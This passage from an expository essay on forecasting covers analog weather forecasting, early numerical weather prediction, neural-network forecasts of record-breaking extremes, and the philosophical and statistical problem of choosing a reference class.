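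Slow, large-scale patterns can also have few degrees of freedom even when the whole system has many. Cecconi and colleagues ran a second version of Lorenz's model, which linked each of five slow variables to ten fast ones that were 20 to 100 times smaller. A close match of the full state involved about ten degrees of freedom, but a rough match involved only about three, because at that tolerance the fast variables were too small to matter. They also expect errors in the slow part to grow more slowly, by a factor of about ten in this model. Someone who wants to forecast only the slow part can therefore use matches that are too rough for forecasting the full state.

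Seasonal forecasters rely on this. In a textbook chapter published by the Climate Prediction Center, the US government's office for seasonal forecasts, van den Dool argues that with about 50 years of data, analogs can handle around three effective degrees of freedom very well. Physical models of the mid-2000s seemed to have seasonal skill in only one or two, and he conjectured that this might be why these expensive models did not easily beat simple statistical methods.

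When a pattern recurs slowly, a short record may contain few close matches, as forecasters found with El Niño, the warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case* (2014) compares sea temperatures in one part of the Pacific during the previous 13 months with those in every year since 1950. Only three of the six closest matches led to an El Niño that winter. The six gave forecasts for the coming January that ranged from 0.3°C below normal to 1.4°C above. This range was somewhat narrower than randomly chosen years would have given, but wider than that of the best models. The record covered only about 60 years, and other ways of measuring similarity could have picked different matches.

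Forecasters can also blend past cases when no single one is close. The Climate Prediction Center's *CPC Constructed Analogue (CA) Statistical Model* gives each past year a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum of past sea temperatures comes as close as desired to the current pattern. It then applies the same weights to what happened after each of those patterns, and the sum is the forecast. This assumes that the patterns' effects roughly add up, so that half of one year's pattern plus half of another's leads to half of each outcome. That seems to be approximately true of seasonal averages, but it would be unreasonable to assume it about the path of a rock rolling down a mountainside.

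### Can enough data replace theory?

In 2008 Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired* magazine, argued that abundant data was making the scientific method obsolete. Hosni and Vulpiani use the library formula to argue against forecasting from data alone. Even with perfect measurements of every relevant quantity, their forecaster cannot find a match once D is moderately large. They reason that an approach that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on messy records of crime or consumer behaviour.

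Real forecasters also do not know which quantities make up the state. The mathematician Floris Takens showed that a long enough record of a single quantity can be used to reconstruct the others if the system is deterministic and has a finite number of dimensions. But the length of the record needed also grows exponentially with D, and Hosni and Vulpiani put the practical limit at a D of five or six.

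Cecconi and colleagues extend the warning to every method that estimates something from how often states recur "without any guess on the underlying dynamics". But the formula gives the time a whole state takes to recur, and a method that learns how the parts affect each other does not need that to happen. Air over Ireland affects air over England by the same rules every day, whatever is happening over Japan, so a few decades of maps contain many examples of those rules. Van den Dool already made some use of this with his small circles. The argument is strong against predicting the future by looking up similar past cases, but weaker against learning from data in general.

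### What the derivation assumes

Kac's lemma applies to a stationary system that keeps revisiting a fixed set of states, each with an unchanging probability. Under those conditions, a match always occurs eventually, and the only difficulty is how long it takes.

The atmosphere meets these conditions only approximately. *The hammam effect* raises the possibility that a warming climate will change the mix of predictable and unpredictable weather patterns. That would also change the waiting times, and a library from a cooler century would contain too many of some patterns and too few of others. The library would still be of some use because it would contain most of the patterns.

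The same is not true of a history in which new kinds of thing appear. No one had nuclear weapons in any war before 1945, so a forecaster in 1950 could not have found a match on that feature by searching further back. The share of matching cases in the record was zero, and Kac's lemma gives no finite wait for an event of probability zero. Maxwell raised an extreme version of this problem when he wrote that, for all anyone knew, an event's exact date and place might be among its causes, "in which case experience would go for nothing".

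Nobody believes that about the weather, and few people believe it about technology, where forecasters have far fewer past cases than meteorologists do. But no record can prove it false, because we have to decide that two events are instances of the same thing before we can count them. Hosni and Vulpiani cite the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who held that calling events repeatable is an assumption the modeler makes and should state openly. The forecaster of 1950 could leave nuclear weapons out of the description and search among earlier wars, which assumes that the weapons made little difference to the outcome. Or she could include them and work out their effects from something other than the record of past wars.

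## What replaced past matches, and has machine learning brought them back?

Meteorologists could reason from physics as well as from past weather. In the early 1900s, the American Cleveland Abbe and the Norwegian Vilhelm Bjerknes each proposed that forecasters measure the present state of the atmosphere and use the laws of motion and heat to calculate what would come next. Forecasters would then not need an earlier day that resembled today. This approach took about half a century to produce useful forecasts.

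### Richardson's forecast

The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson, who joined the Met Office in 1913, worked out the full procedure and tried it by hand. Lynch (2022) describes the attempt in *Richardson's Forecast*. Richardson divided the atmosphere into columns about 200 kilometres across, with five layers in each. Seven numbers gave the pressure, temperature, density and water content of the air in each cell, and its speed in three directions. Seven equations gave each number's rate of change. Multiplying that rate by a length of time gave the change, and the new numbers could then be used to start another step.

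Richardson tested this on two columns over central Europe, using observations from the morning of 20 May 1910. The arithmetic took him about two years. In his 1922 book, he reported a calculated pressure change near Munich of 145 millibars in six hours, about a seventh of total atmospheric pressure, when the actual pressure hardly changed. Napier Shaw, reviewing the book in *Nature*, wrote that "the wildest guess" would have been no further off.

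The equations were right, but the wind measurements were not quite accurate enough. Pressure at the ground rises when slightly more air flows into the column above than flows out. This net flow is a small difference between large flows, so small errors in the winds can make it much too big. In the real atmosphere, such an imbalance sets off gravity waves, fast ripples in the air that soon even it out. Richardson calculated the rate of change at one moment and applied it to six hours, as if the imbalance would last that long.

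Lynch later smoothed the fast waves out of Richardson's starting data and recalculated the pressure change. The result was less than one millibar, close to the observed change.

### Removing the fast waves

Richardson estimated that 64,000 people would have to calculate together just to keep up with the weather. Electronic computers made the arithmetic feasible after the Second World War. The mathematician John von Neumann started a meteorology project at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and persuaded the meteorologist Jule Charney to lead it.

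The fast waves were still a problem. A calculation that moves forward in steps becomes unstable unless

grid spacing ÷ time step > speed of the fastest wave

Charney, Fjortoft and von Neumann (1950) put the speed of these waves at about 300 metres per second in *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation*. At that speed, they would have needed time steps of 15 minutes or less, or nearly 100 steps for a one-day forecast, which was too many for their computer.

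Charney had already found a way to simplify the equations so that fast waves could not occur in them at all. The simplified equations also needed only the pressure pattern as a starting point, so errors in the measured winds could no longer ruin the forecast. The simplest version treats the atmosphere as a single layer and tracks how fast the air is spinning:

spin relative to the ground + spin from the Earth's rotation = constant, for each parcel of air as it moves

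In the northern hemisphere, air that moves north gains spin from the Earth's rotation and has to lose some of its own, which bends its path back towards the south. This is enough to produce the large waves in the high-level winds that steer storms. Removing the fast waves let the team use time steps of up to three hours.

Hosni and Vulpiani conclude that Richardson's equations were unsuitable because they were too accurate, and that forecasting had to wait for a coarser description of the atmosphere. That was true for the data and computers of 1950. But Lynch corrected Richardson's forecast by changing only the starting data. Forecasters began with the simplified equations and returned to the full ones in the 1970s, when supercomputers could handle them.

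### The ENIAC forecasts

In March 1950 the Princeton group borrowed ENIAC, a US Army computer in Maryland that broke down every few hours. They worked for 33 days and nights and produced four one-day forecasts for dates in January and February 1949. Each forecast took about as long to compute as the 24 hours it covered.

Charney and colleagues called their forecast from 5 January, which involved an intense storm over the United States, "uniformly poor". The forecasts from 30 and 31 January correctly predicted several large shifts in the winds over North America and Europe. Of the 20 low-pressure troughs the team checked, 16 moved too slowly in the forecasts.

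Lynch (2008), in *The ENIAC Forecasts*, recreated the four forecasts and scored them. Measured by the typical size of the error, persistence did about as well as the forecasts or better in three of the four cases. On a score that measures how well a forecast predicts the slopes in the pressure pattern, three of the four forecasts were substantially better than persistence. The slopes matter more to a forecaster because they determine the winds, so the meteorologists of 1950 were probably right to be encouraged, although they had only four forecasts, all of past weather.

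Yang (2025) reports in *The First Compute Arms Race* that the first operational computer forecasts in the United States, in 1955, were disappointing, and that computers only began to outperform human forecasters around 1960. The American forecasters tried more realistic models with several atmospheric layers, but these performed poorly, so they went back to the single-layer model, which remained useful for almost a decade. The Met Office preferred a more complex model from the start but had to borrow computers to run it, and it made little progress until it got its own in 1959.

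### Why the forecasts kept improving

*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been improving by about one day per decade, so that a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. According to *Talking about the weather* in the Irish Times, a modern one-week forecast is about as good as a three-day forecast was in 1980. Four conditions made these improvements possible.

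Forecasters knew the equations, which come from classical physics and hold for unprecedented weather as well as ordinary weather. Bauer and colleagues note that forecasts captured Hurricane Sandy's unusual path in 2012 eight days ahead. The storm turned west into the US coast. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) calls that turn unique, so a search for analogs would have found nothing close. In practice the physics is incomplete, because clouds and turbulence are often smaller than a grid cell and models have to use approximate formulas for their average effect.

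Forecasters could also measure the starting state of the atmosphere. Weather services combine millions of observations with a recent short forecast, which fills in places without measurements. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which has few weather stations, were once much worse than those for the northern hemisphere. They caught up around 1999, when forecasters learned to make better use of satellite data.

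Forecasters could check their forecasts against the weather every day, which matters because a single forecast can be very misleading. Richardson's failure put people off a sound method for decades. In contrast, when the Met Office presented its first operational computer forecast to the press in November 1965, the forecast was excellent, but according to Yang, the Met Office didn't produce a better one for several months. Frequent scoring also helps forecasters find the causes of their errors. Bauer and colleagues traced a bad six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014 to the tropical Pacific, where there had been few wind observations. When they reran the forecast with that region kept close to its real state, the error fell by about half.

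Finally, forecasters found a way to express uncertainty. They run an **ensemble**, a set of model runs that start from slightly different states, all consistent with the measurements, and they often vary the approximate formulas too. If 15 of 50 runs produce rain, the forecast chance of rain is roughly 30%, and forecasters can check whether it rains on about 30% of days with that forecast.

### Forecasts learned from past weather

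In the 2020s, neural networks began to match or beat physical models on many forecast scores. They usually learn from global weather since 1979, as reconstructed in ECMWF's ERA5 dataset. In training, a typical network receives the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts the state a few hours later, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce its error. To forecast several days ahead, the network uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. This takes minutes on a single graphics processor, whereas a physical model needs a supercomputer. ECMWF has run its own network, AIFS, in its regular service since February 2025, alongside its physical model.

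Machine learning has brought back forecasting from the record of past weather, but without the matching. A network learns how the parts of a weather pattern affect each other, so it can calculate what follows from a pattern that has never occurred. This makes it closer to numerical weather prediction than to the Navy's search through old maps, except that it estimates the rules from data. The data may not show which rules apply to conditions more extreme than any in the record.

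The networks also still depend on physical models. ECMWF produces ERA5 by combining observations with a physical model, and the networks usually take their starting states from the same kind of process. ECMWF says the skill of AIFS is limited by that of its training data. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to remove this dependence by forecasting directly from observations. The method can produce medium-range forecasts but is still at the research stage.

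### Tests on unprecedented weather

In a study published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2025, Yongqiang Sun and colleagues tested whether a neural network could forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. According to Lerner and Cerf, writing for the University of California, the researchers trained the network on decades of weather data after removing every hurricane stronger than Category 2 on the five-point scale. They then gave it the conditions that come a few days before a Category 5 hurricane. The network predicted a storm but always put it at about Category 2.

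In another version, the researchers removed hurricanes only from the Atlantic and left those in the Pacific. This time the network could forecast strong Atlantic hurricanes. An analog search that compared maps of the Atlantic would have found no match, so this is good evidence that the network had learned something more general than a list of past cases. It also means that whether an event is unprecedented depends on where one looks, because the network needed a precedent but could use one from another ocean.

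Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2026) used real record-breaking weather instead of removing data. They looked for weather in 2018 and 2020 that broke local records set between 1979 and 2017, according to Tandon's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (2026). In 2020 alone, they found about 160,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records. They compared three neural networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's high-resolution physical model.

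Across all weather in 2020, two of the three networks had smaller errors than the physical model. For record heat, the physical model was more accurate than all three, and the results for record cold and wind were similar. The networks predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew the further the weather exceeded the previous record. Erich Fischer, a co-author, called this a "warning shot" against replacing physical models too quickly.

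### Was the comparison fair?

Several replies appeared within months. Their main objection is that the networks and the physical model were forecasting different things. Training rewarded the three networks for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a city's record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 20% chance of reaching 43°C and an 80% chance of reaching 38°C. The average is 39°C, so even a perfect forecast of the average will miss a new record if one occurs. A single run of a physical model produces one possible outcome, so it will sometimes correctly predict a record and sometimes predict one that doesn't occur.

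Zhang's team scored the models only when a record fell, which leaves out false alarms. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that physical models usually score better this way, while the networks generally score better when false alarms count more heavily than misses. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the average would show errors that grow with the size of the record. Zhang's finding of such growth is therefore weak evidence that networks cannot extrapolate.

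*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, between ensembles. It compares two Google networks that produce many possible outcomes, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physical ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. It also includes a version of the physical ensemble with a simple statistical correction. The first two columns of figures show how much each system improved on the uncorrected physical ensemble three days ahead. The last column shows the share of heat records that were hotter than every run in the ensemble, for forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.

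| Forecast | Improvement on all temperatures | Improvement on the chance of record heat | Records hotter than every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | – | – | 39–45% |
| Physical ensemble, corrected | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

The correction is a form of reference class forecasting, applied to the model's own errors. Wessel and colleagues fitted it to forecasts from 2018 and 2019 and their outcomes, much as Flyvbjerg derives an uplift from past overruns. It greatly reduced the number of records that the physical ensemble missed completely. Some of that improvement came from overcorrection, because the corrected forecasts predicted records about 40% more often than they occurred. Even so, the structural model worked better with a record of its past errors than it did alone.

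The comparison also depends on which estimate of the actual weather the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational estimate, which contained about 796,000 cases of record heat in 2022. Another estimate, ERA5, contained about 623,000, and only 317,000 cases were in both. When they scored the forecasts against ERA5 instead, the two networks lost most of their advantage and sometimes did worse than the physical ensemble at predicting records. When the forecasts were scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the networks were ahead again, but by a smaller margin. Even so, 50–52% of records at the stations were hotter than every run of the networks, compared with 62–63% for the physical ensemble.

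Wessel and colleagues counted records against the years 1979 to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 had trained on weather up to 2021, so some of the records in 2022 may have had a local precedent in its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using records from 1979 to 2021. They compared four AI ensembles with the physical ensemble, raising the threshold step by step beyond the old record. As the threshold rose, the advantage of the AI ensembles grew for heat but shrank for wind.

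They attribute part of the networks' growing advantage on heat to the physical ensemble predicting extreme records too often. Wessel and colleagues, who used a finer grid and a different estimate of the actual weather, found that the ensemble predicted records too rarely. The networks' lead on record heat seems fairly well established, but the reason for it still seems uncertain.

Researchers have also re-examined the three networks in Zhang's study. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrects every model's forecasts in the same way before comparing them, and finds that GraphCast and FuXi are usually more informative about extremes than the physical model. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* finds the models about equally informative. Neither result supports the view that these networks are useless once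 the weather passes a local record.

None of this overturns the hurricane experiment. A local record is often ordinary weather somewhere else. London broke its record in July 2022 with a temperature that would be unremarkable in Madrid or Baghdad, and the Pacific hurricanes suggest that a network can apply what it learned in one region to another. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tests three AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones and finds that two of them improve on the physical ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than globally. But those networks had strong cyclones in their training data, while the networks in Sun's experiment had none above Category 2 from anywhere in the world. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out a failure under such conditions.

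### Making the missing cases

One proposed remedy is to build more physics into the networks. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that adding limits to keep the model's outputs physically consistent substantially improved its rain forecasts. These limits can rule out impossible weather, but they don't teach a network how a Category 5 hurricane develops.

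Sun's team is working on a more direct remedy, in which a network helps steer a physical model towards extreme events and then learns from the results. Jonathan Weare, a member of the team, argues that just extending the training data will not work, because extreme events are so rare that researchers need to choose which ones to simulate. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) also pairs a network with a physical climate model to find rare events.

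Hakim and Agrawal searched for small changes in starting conditions that would turn a real, ordinary hurricane into an extreme one. They used a weather model that can calculate how such changes would alter the outcome. Their main example is Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022. After small changes to its starting conditions, the simulated storm turned west as Sandy had, and its central pressure fell more than 20 millibars below Sandy's. They produced similar results from four other hurricanes. Such storms could serve as training data or help emergency planners, but they are only as believable as the model that produced them, because there are no observations to check them against.

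### Analogs from simulated climates

Forecasters can now also search simulated weather for analogs. The historical record is far too short, but a climate model can produce thousands of years of artificial weather. *The Effects of Unresolved Scales on Analogue Forecasting Ensembles* (Platzer and Chapron, 2025) lists simulations alongside observations and past forecasts as sources of analogs.

Landsberg, Barnes and Newman (2025), in *AI-Informed Model Analogs for Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Prediction*, used this method for forecasts about two weeks to two months ahead, a range that is difficult for physical models. Their daily forecasts used a library of 500 simulated years, about six times as long as the real record they tested against. The library formula implies that the extra length would bring the best match about 45% closer with three effective degrees of freedom, but only about 17% closer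 with ten, so a longer library alone would not have been enough for a complicated pattern.

They also had to decide where a match mattered most, a problem the Navy had struggled with. Landsberg and colleagues trained a neural network on pairs of simulated maps to learn which parts of the map best predicted whether two states would develop alike. They used the resulting map of weights to choose the analogs. For summer temperatures in Southern California three to four weeks ahead, the weights were highest around the western United States and the North Pacific.

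The forecaster had to say whether those weeks would be cold, normal or warm. A random guess among three equally common categories is wrong two times in three. With 1,500 analogs from the simulated library, Landsberg and colleagues reduced the error rate on real weather by just over 4% compared with climatology. The reduction was over 9% for the quarter of forecasts on which the analogs agreed most, so agreement gave some indication of which forecasts to trust. The gains were small, but the method beat persistence and analogs chosen by matching the whole globe or only the local region.

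El Niño is easier to forecast because it changes slowly and involves fewer quantities. *Multi-decadal variation of ENSO forecast skill since the late 1800s* (2023) draws analogs from simulations of the preindustrial climate, choosing states that match observed sea surface temperature and height. This avoids running a full climate model for each forecast, which made it possible to test forecasts for more than a century of past El Niños. Lou, Newman and Hoell (2022), in *Multi-year variation of ENSO forecast skill since the late 1800s*, report that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration also uses model analogs for real-time seasonal forecasts.

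A simulated library can contain states that nobody has observed, but it also contains the climate model's errors. Landsberg and colleagues defined "warm" and "cold" separately for the simulated and the real climate, so that a model that ran too hot would not make every forecast warm. This corrects a steady bias, but it would not help if the model left out a process that decides the outcome, because every case in the library would leave it out too. Weather forecasters can detect such errors because they can compare the simulations with decades of observations and check new forecasts every few weeks.

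## How should a reference class be chosen?

The US Navy could compare rules for picking analogs by scoring each rule on dozens of forecasts. Someone forecasting the effects of a new technology has only one case to predict and a short list of earlier technologies to draw on, and different choices from that list can produce very different forecasts.

The English logician John Venn illustrated this difficulty in the nineteenth century with the example of John Smith, a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. To estimate Smith's chance of living to 61, an insurer could look at how many Englishmen of 50 live that long, or at how many people with tuberculosis do. Smith belongs to both groups, and their death rates differ. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, named this the problem of the reference class.

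Judges and doctors also have to choose reference classes. Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, describe the case of Charles Shonubi, whom officers caught at Kennedy Airport in New York with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. He had possibly made eight such trips, and the court needed the total quantity to sentence him. A government statistician estimated it from the Nigerian smugglers caught at the airport between Shonubi's first and last known trips. But Shonubi was also a toll collector from New Jersey, and an estimate based on the average toll collector would have been zero. Chang and colleagues also cite a comparison of three well-tested risk scores for heart disease. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used.

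In 2007, the philosopher Alan Hájek distinguished two problems. The metaphysical problem is whether John Smith has a single true probability of reaching 61. The practical problem is which reference class someone who needs a probability estimate should use.

### Does a single case have a true probability?

Richard von Mises, who developed the frequency theory in the early twentieth century, held that probability belongs only to long series of similar events. His theory did not apply to the chance of winning a particular battle, just as the physicist's concept of work does not apply to the "work" an actor does in reciting a part. This view is consistent, but it rules out most of the forecasts people want.

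Other philosophers define probability differently, but Hájek argued that every definition has its own version of the problem. If a probability is the share of equally possible outcomes, someone has to decide how to divide up the outcomes. If it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, someone has to decide which of Smith's circumstances belong to the set-up. If it is a degree of belief, a sensible believer will want it to fit the evidence, so they must decide which death rates bear on Smith.

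Someone who accepts no such constraint on their degrees of belief can avoid the reference class problem by picking any number. Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, recounts that Hájek dismissed accounts like this as "no-theory theories" because they offer too little guidance about what to believe or do. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes the similar point that calling a patient's risk a degree of belief doesn't help a doctor who is unsure which facts should shape that belief.

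Hájek's answer to the metaphysical problem was that probabilities are always conditional. On this view, Smith has one chance of reaching 61 given that he is a fifty-year-old Englishman and another given that he also has tuberculosis, but he has no unconditional chance. Hubert proposes instead that the laws of physics determine how often a process would produce a result if it were repeated indefinitely. That is plausible for a coin toss, but Hubert accepts that people usually can't derive these frequencies from physics for complex systems, so the insurer still has to choose a class.

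Höltgen (2026) replies in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this view, every probability comes from a prediction method, which simplifies the case and turns the simplified description into a number. Even choosing the class doesn't settle the number, since two insurers may use different mortality tables for the same group. Höltgen instead judges a method by its calibration, meaning whether its probabilities add up to the number of events that happen.

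Höltgen gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose that carrying one on a dry day causes one unit of annoyance and getting wet causes three. Carrying it then makes sense whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast and likewise at every other level, no other threshold would cause less annoyance over the year. Using this threshold doesn't require knowing whether tomorrow has a true probability of rain. Different methods may be calibrated on different groups of cases, so the forecaster chooses one that is calibrated on the group she cares about.

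This is a good answer for weather forecasters and insurers, who can count outcomes over many cases. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, show how counting can also settle disagreements between models. Suppose one model gives a thousand patients a 70% chance of returning to hospital and another gives the same patients 30%. However many return, at least one model will be wrong by 20 percentage points or more, and an analyst can correct it. Repeating this removes most of the large disagreements. But it doesn't help with a forecast about one patient, and Roth and Tolbert conclude that the reference class problem remains for such cases.

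Höltgen largely concedes this, but argues that calibration in the past is evidence of calibration in the future, and gives a bound on how often a sample of past forecasts will be misleading. If a method is off by 20 points on average, it will look accurate to within 5 points in at most about 57% of samples of 50 forecasts, 10% of samples of 200, and 0.4% of samples of 500. The bound therefore gives little assurance when the sample is small. For a few grave decisions, Höltgen thinks calibration is too much to hope for, although a good past record still gives some reason to trust a method. The practical problem therefore largely remains for a forecast about a new technology.

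### Narrow and broad classes

A life insurer can't find anyone identical to a customer, so it has to compare her with people who differ from her in some ways, and each difference may affect the death rate. Broadening the reference class makes the estimate of its death rate more reliable because the class has more members, but those members may resemble the customer less.

The usual way to weigh these two errors is to add their squares:

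expected squared error ≈ (class's true rate − case's true rate)² + p(1 − p) ÷ n

where p is the rate in the class and n is the number of members. (Anyone who rejects true rates for single cases can read the second one as the rate among very similar cases.) Suppose that both rates are near 40%. Chance alone will typically put the estimate off by about 22 points in a class of 5 and 7 points in a class of 50. If the class of 5 has the right rate, the class of 50 will still give the better estimate unless its own rate is wrong by more than about 21 points. Unfortunately, five cases are too few to show whether it is.

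The matching formula from weather forecasting roughly estimates how dissimilar the members of a class would be. If 50 past technologies are described by D independent features that affect the outcome, such as equipment cost or the number of trades that could use the technology, the nearest match lies at about 50^(−1/D) of the full range. A class of the k nearest technologies extends to about (k/50)^(1/D) of it.

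| Features that matter | Distance to the nearest match | Distance covered by a class of 5 | Distance covered by a class of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

If three features matter, the nearest technology is a loose match and the twentieth-nearest is a poor one. If ten matter, even the nearest is a poor match, and a forecaster would have to search about 460,000 technologies to find one as close as the nearest in the three-feature case. With ten features, cutting the class from 20 members to 5 improves the similarity only slightly, so the forecaster may as well keep all 20.

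The illustration leaves out a lot. Nobody has measured past technologies on a common set of scales or knows how many features matter. The formula also omits the constant that made matches for the Brittany winds closer than expected. Past technologies are not independent cases, since electric lighting and electric motors drew on the same power stations. People also tend to remember the technologies that succeeded. A new technology may lie outside the range of all the old ones.

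The illustration is also too pessimistic because it ignores how strongly the outcome depends on the features being matched. A distant match can still be useful if that dependence is weak. For example, railways and bridges differ in many ways, but both usually go over budget.

### Rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. If John Smith is an Englishman in his fifties with tuberculosis, an insurer with good records of such patients would use those. The rule leaves the insurer to decide how many records are enough, and it fails when two narrow classes overlap but neither contains the other. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, gives the example of Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not. Figures for Republican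 Quakers would help, but a forecaster may not have any.

In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (2009), the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposes a statistical test for choosing a reference class. He imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and must show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants the court to compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, because their normal risk is low. The company would rather compare her with smokers. Cheng argues that choosing between such classes is the same problem as fitting a curve to a set of points. A curve with too many bends follows random noise in the data and predicts new points badly, and a class defined by too many attributes has the same problem.

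Statisticians have criteria for judging when extra complexity is worth it. The main one in Cheng's full essay, according to a University of Kent blog post, is Akaike's information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates, and L is the probability it gives to the data. A lower score is better. Suppose that 20 of 50 past technologies led to a ban somewhere, including 6 of the 10 medical ones and 14 of the other 40. A single class with a rate of 40% scores 69.30, and two classes with rates of 60% and 35% score 69.26. These scores are too close to favor either model, so they don't settle whether a forecaster should say 40% or 60% for a new medical technology. With 500 technologies in the same proportions, the scores would be 675.0 and 656.6, which clearly favors two classes.

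Cheng says that the test only ranks the classes that somebody has proposed, and that no one knows how to find the best class of all. Ranking those is enough for a court, which only has to decide between the two sides. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* identifies a more serious limit, which is that such criteria cannot correct for overfitting when people design the models after seeing the data or try too many models without a good reason for each. Forecasts from past technologies are especially exposed to this problem because anyone who proposes electricity or nuclear power as a precedent already knows how it turned out.

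With enough data, a computer can build the classes and test them. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) does this with records of 21,808 US firms from 1950 to 2019. To forecast a firm's sales growth, the method ranks past firms on variables such as earlier growth and profit margins. It then gathers at least 20 firms with similar ranks and uses the distribution of their later growth as the forecast. Theising checked whether actual growth fell in each part of that distribution as often as predicted, for example in the lowest tenth about a tenth of the time.

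Past sales growth and past operating margins were particularly useful for choosing the class. Condensing many variables into a few combined ones improved the results by 38% to 71%, depending on the forecast horizon. One would expect this from the matching formula. Theising also has to assume that the relation between the variables and later growth stays roughly the same over time.

A forecaster with 50 past technologies cannot copy this. The minimum class of 20 would use two fifths of the cases, leaving too few outcomes to test the choice. Cheng's criterion can be applied to 50 cases but will often end in a tie. Reichenbach's rule requires less data but more judgement from the forecaster. For a new technology, the choice of class will therefore depend heavily on an argument about causes.

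### When forecasters disagree about the class

In *Model combination and adjustment*, Muehlhauser (2013) bases the choice between an outside view and an inside view mainly on causes. An outside view works best when the past cases have a similar causal structure to the new one, while an inside view works best when people understand the causes well and there are few similar cases.

Muehlhauser's example is the speed of computer processors. It had risen for decades across several kinds of hardware, which suggested that it would keep rising, but it stalled around 2004 because of heat and power consumption. A reader suspected that the example relied on hindsight, and a researcher checked the chip industry's old planning reports and posted the results in the comments. The industry had warned of a barrier at about the right time, but the researcher found nobody who had predicted that the industry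 would actually hit it, and the speeds projected in reports up to 2005 were still much too high.

When a case has neither close precedents nor well-understood causes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recommends reasoning loosely about the causes and drawing only rough conclusions. He complains that everyone who takes the outside view picks a different class and gets a different answer, a dispute that people call "reference class tennis". The economist Robin Hanson prefers categories that a community of researchers has already found useful on related problems, because new ones are too easy to invent. His rule would limit the number of candidate classes, but a category that is useful for many familiar cases can still leave out whatever is new about the next one.

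*Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends using several classes, weighted by relevance, and then adjusting the result for anything specific the forecaster knows. A visitor choosing a restaurant might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and her own liking for Asian food. If she has just eaten a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour, she should adjust her forecast of the meal. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2014) calls this general approach cluster thinking and contrasts it with sequence thinking, which follows a single chain of best guesses to its conclusion.

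### How much the weights matter

A puzzle that Roth and Tolbert discuss shows how much the result can depend on the weights. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom 10 paid. Ten spectators are former Boy Scouts, and 9 of those paid. Three spectators are Canadian, and 2 of those paid. Alfred is the only spectator who is both. How likely is it that he got in without paying?

The rate of non-payment is 99% for all spectators, 10% for former scouts and 33% for Canadians. A weighted average of the three can give almost anything in between:

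| Weights (all spectators, scouts, Canadians) | Chance that Alfred didn't pay |
|---|---|
| Equal | 47% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 84% |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 21% |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 38% |
| In proportion to the size of each class | 98% |

Weighting by size may look objective, but here it nearly ignores the two facts that set Alfred apart.

A forecaster can also use the base rate as a starting point, or prior, and update it with each further fact. Among all spectators, the odds are 99 to 1 that Alfred didn't pay. Only 1 in 990 non-payers is a former scout, compared with 9 in 10 payers. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two shares, so the odds fall to 1 to 9, or 10%. Only 1 in 990 non-payers is Canadian, compared with 2 in 10 payers, and a second multiplication lowers the odds to about 1 to 1,800, or 0.06%.

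This is far below all three original rates, whereas an average always falls within their range. It is also nearly right. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian. Alfred is the only Canadian scout, so he certainly paid. The puzzle's inventors presumably didn't intend this, but it shows that choosing a class, or averaging several, can discard information the forecaster already has.

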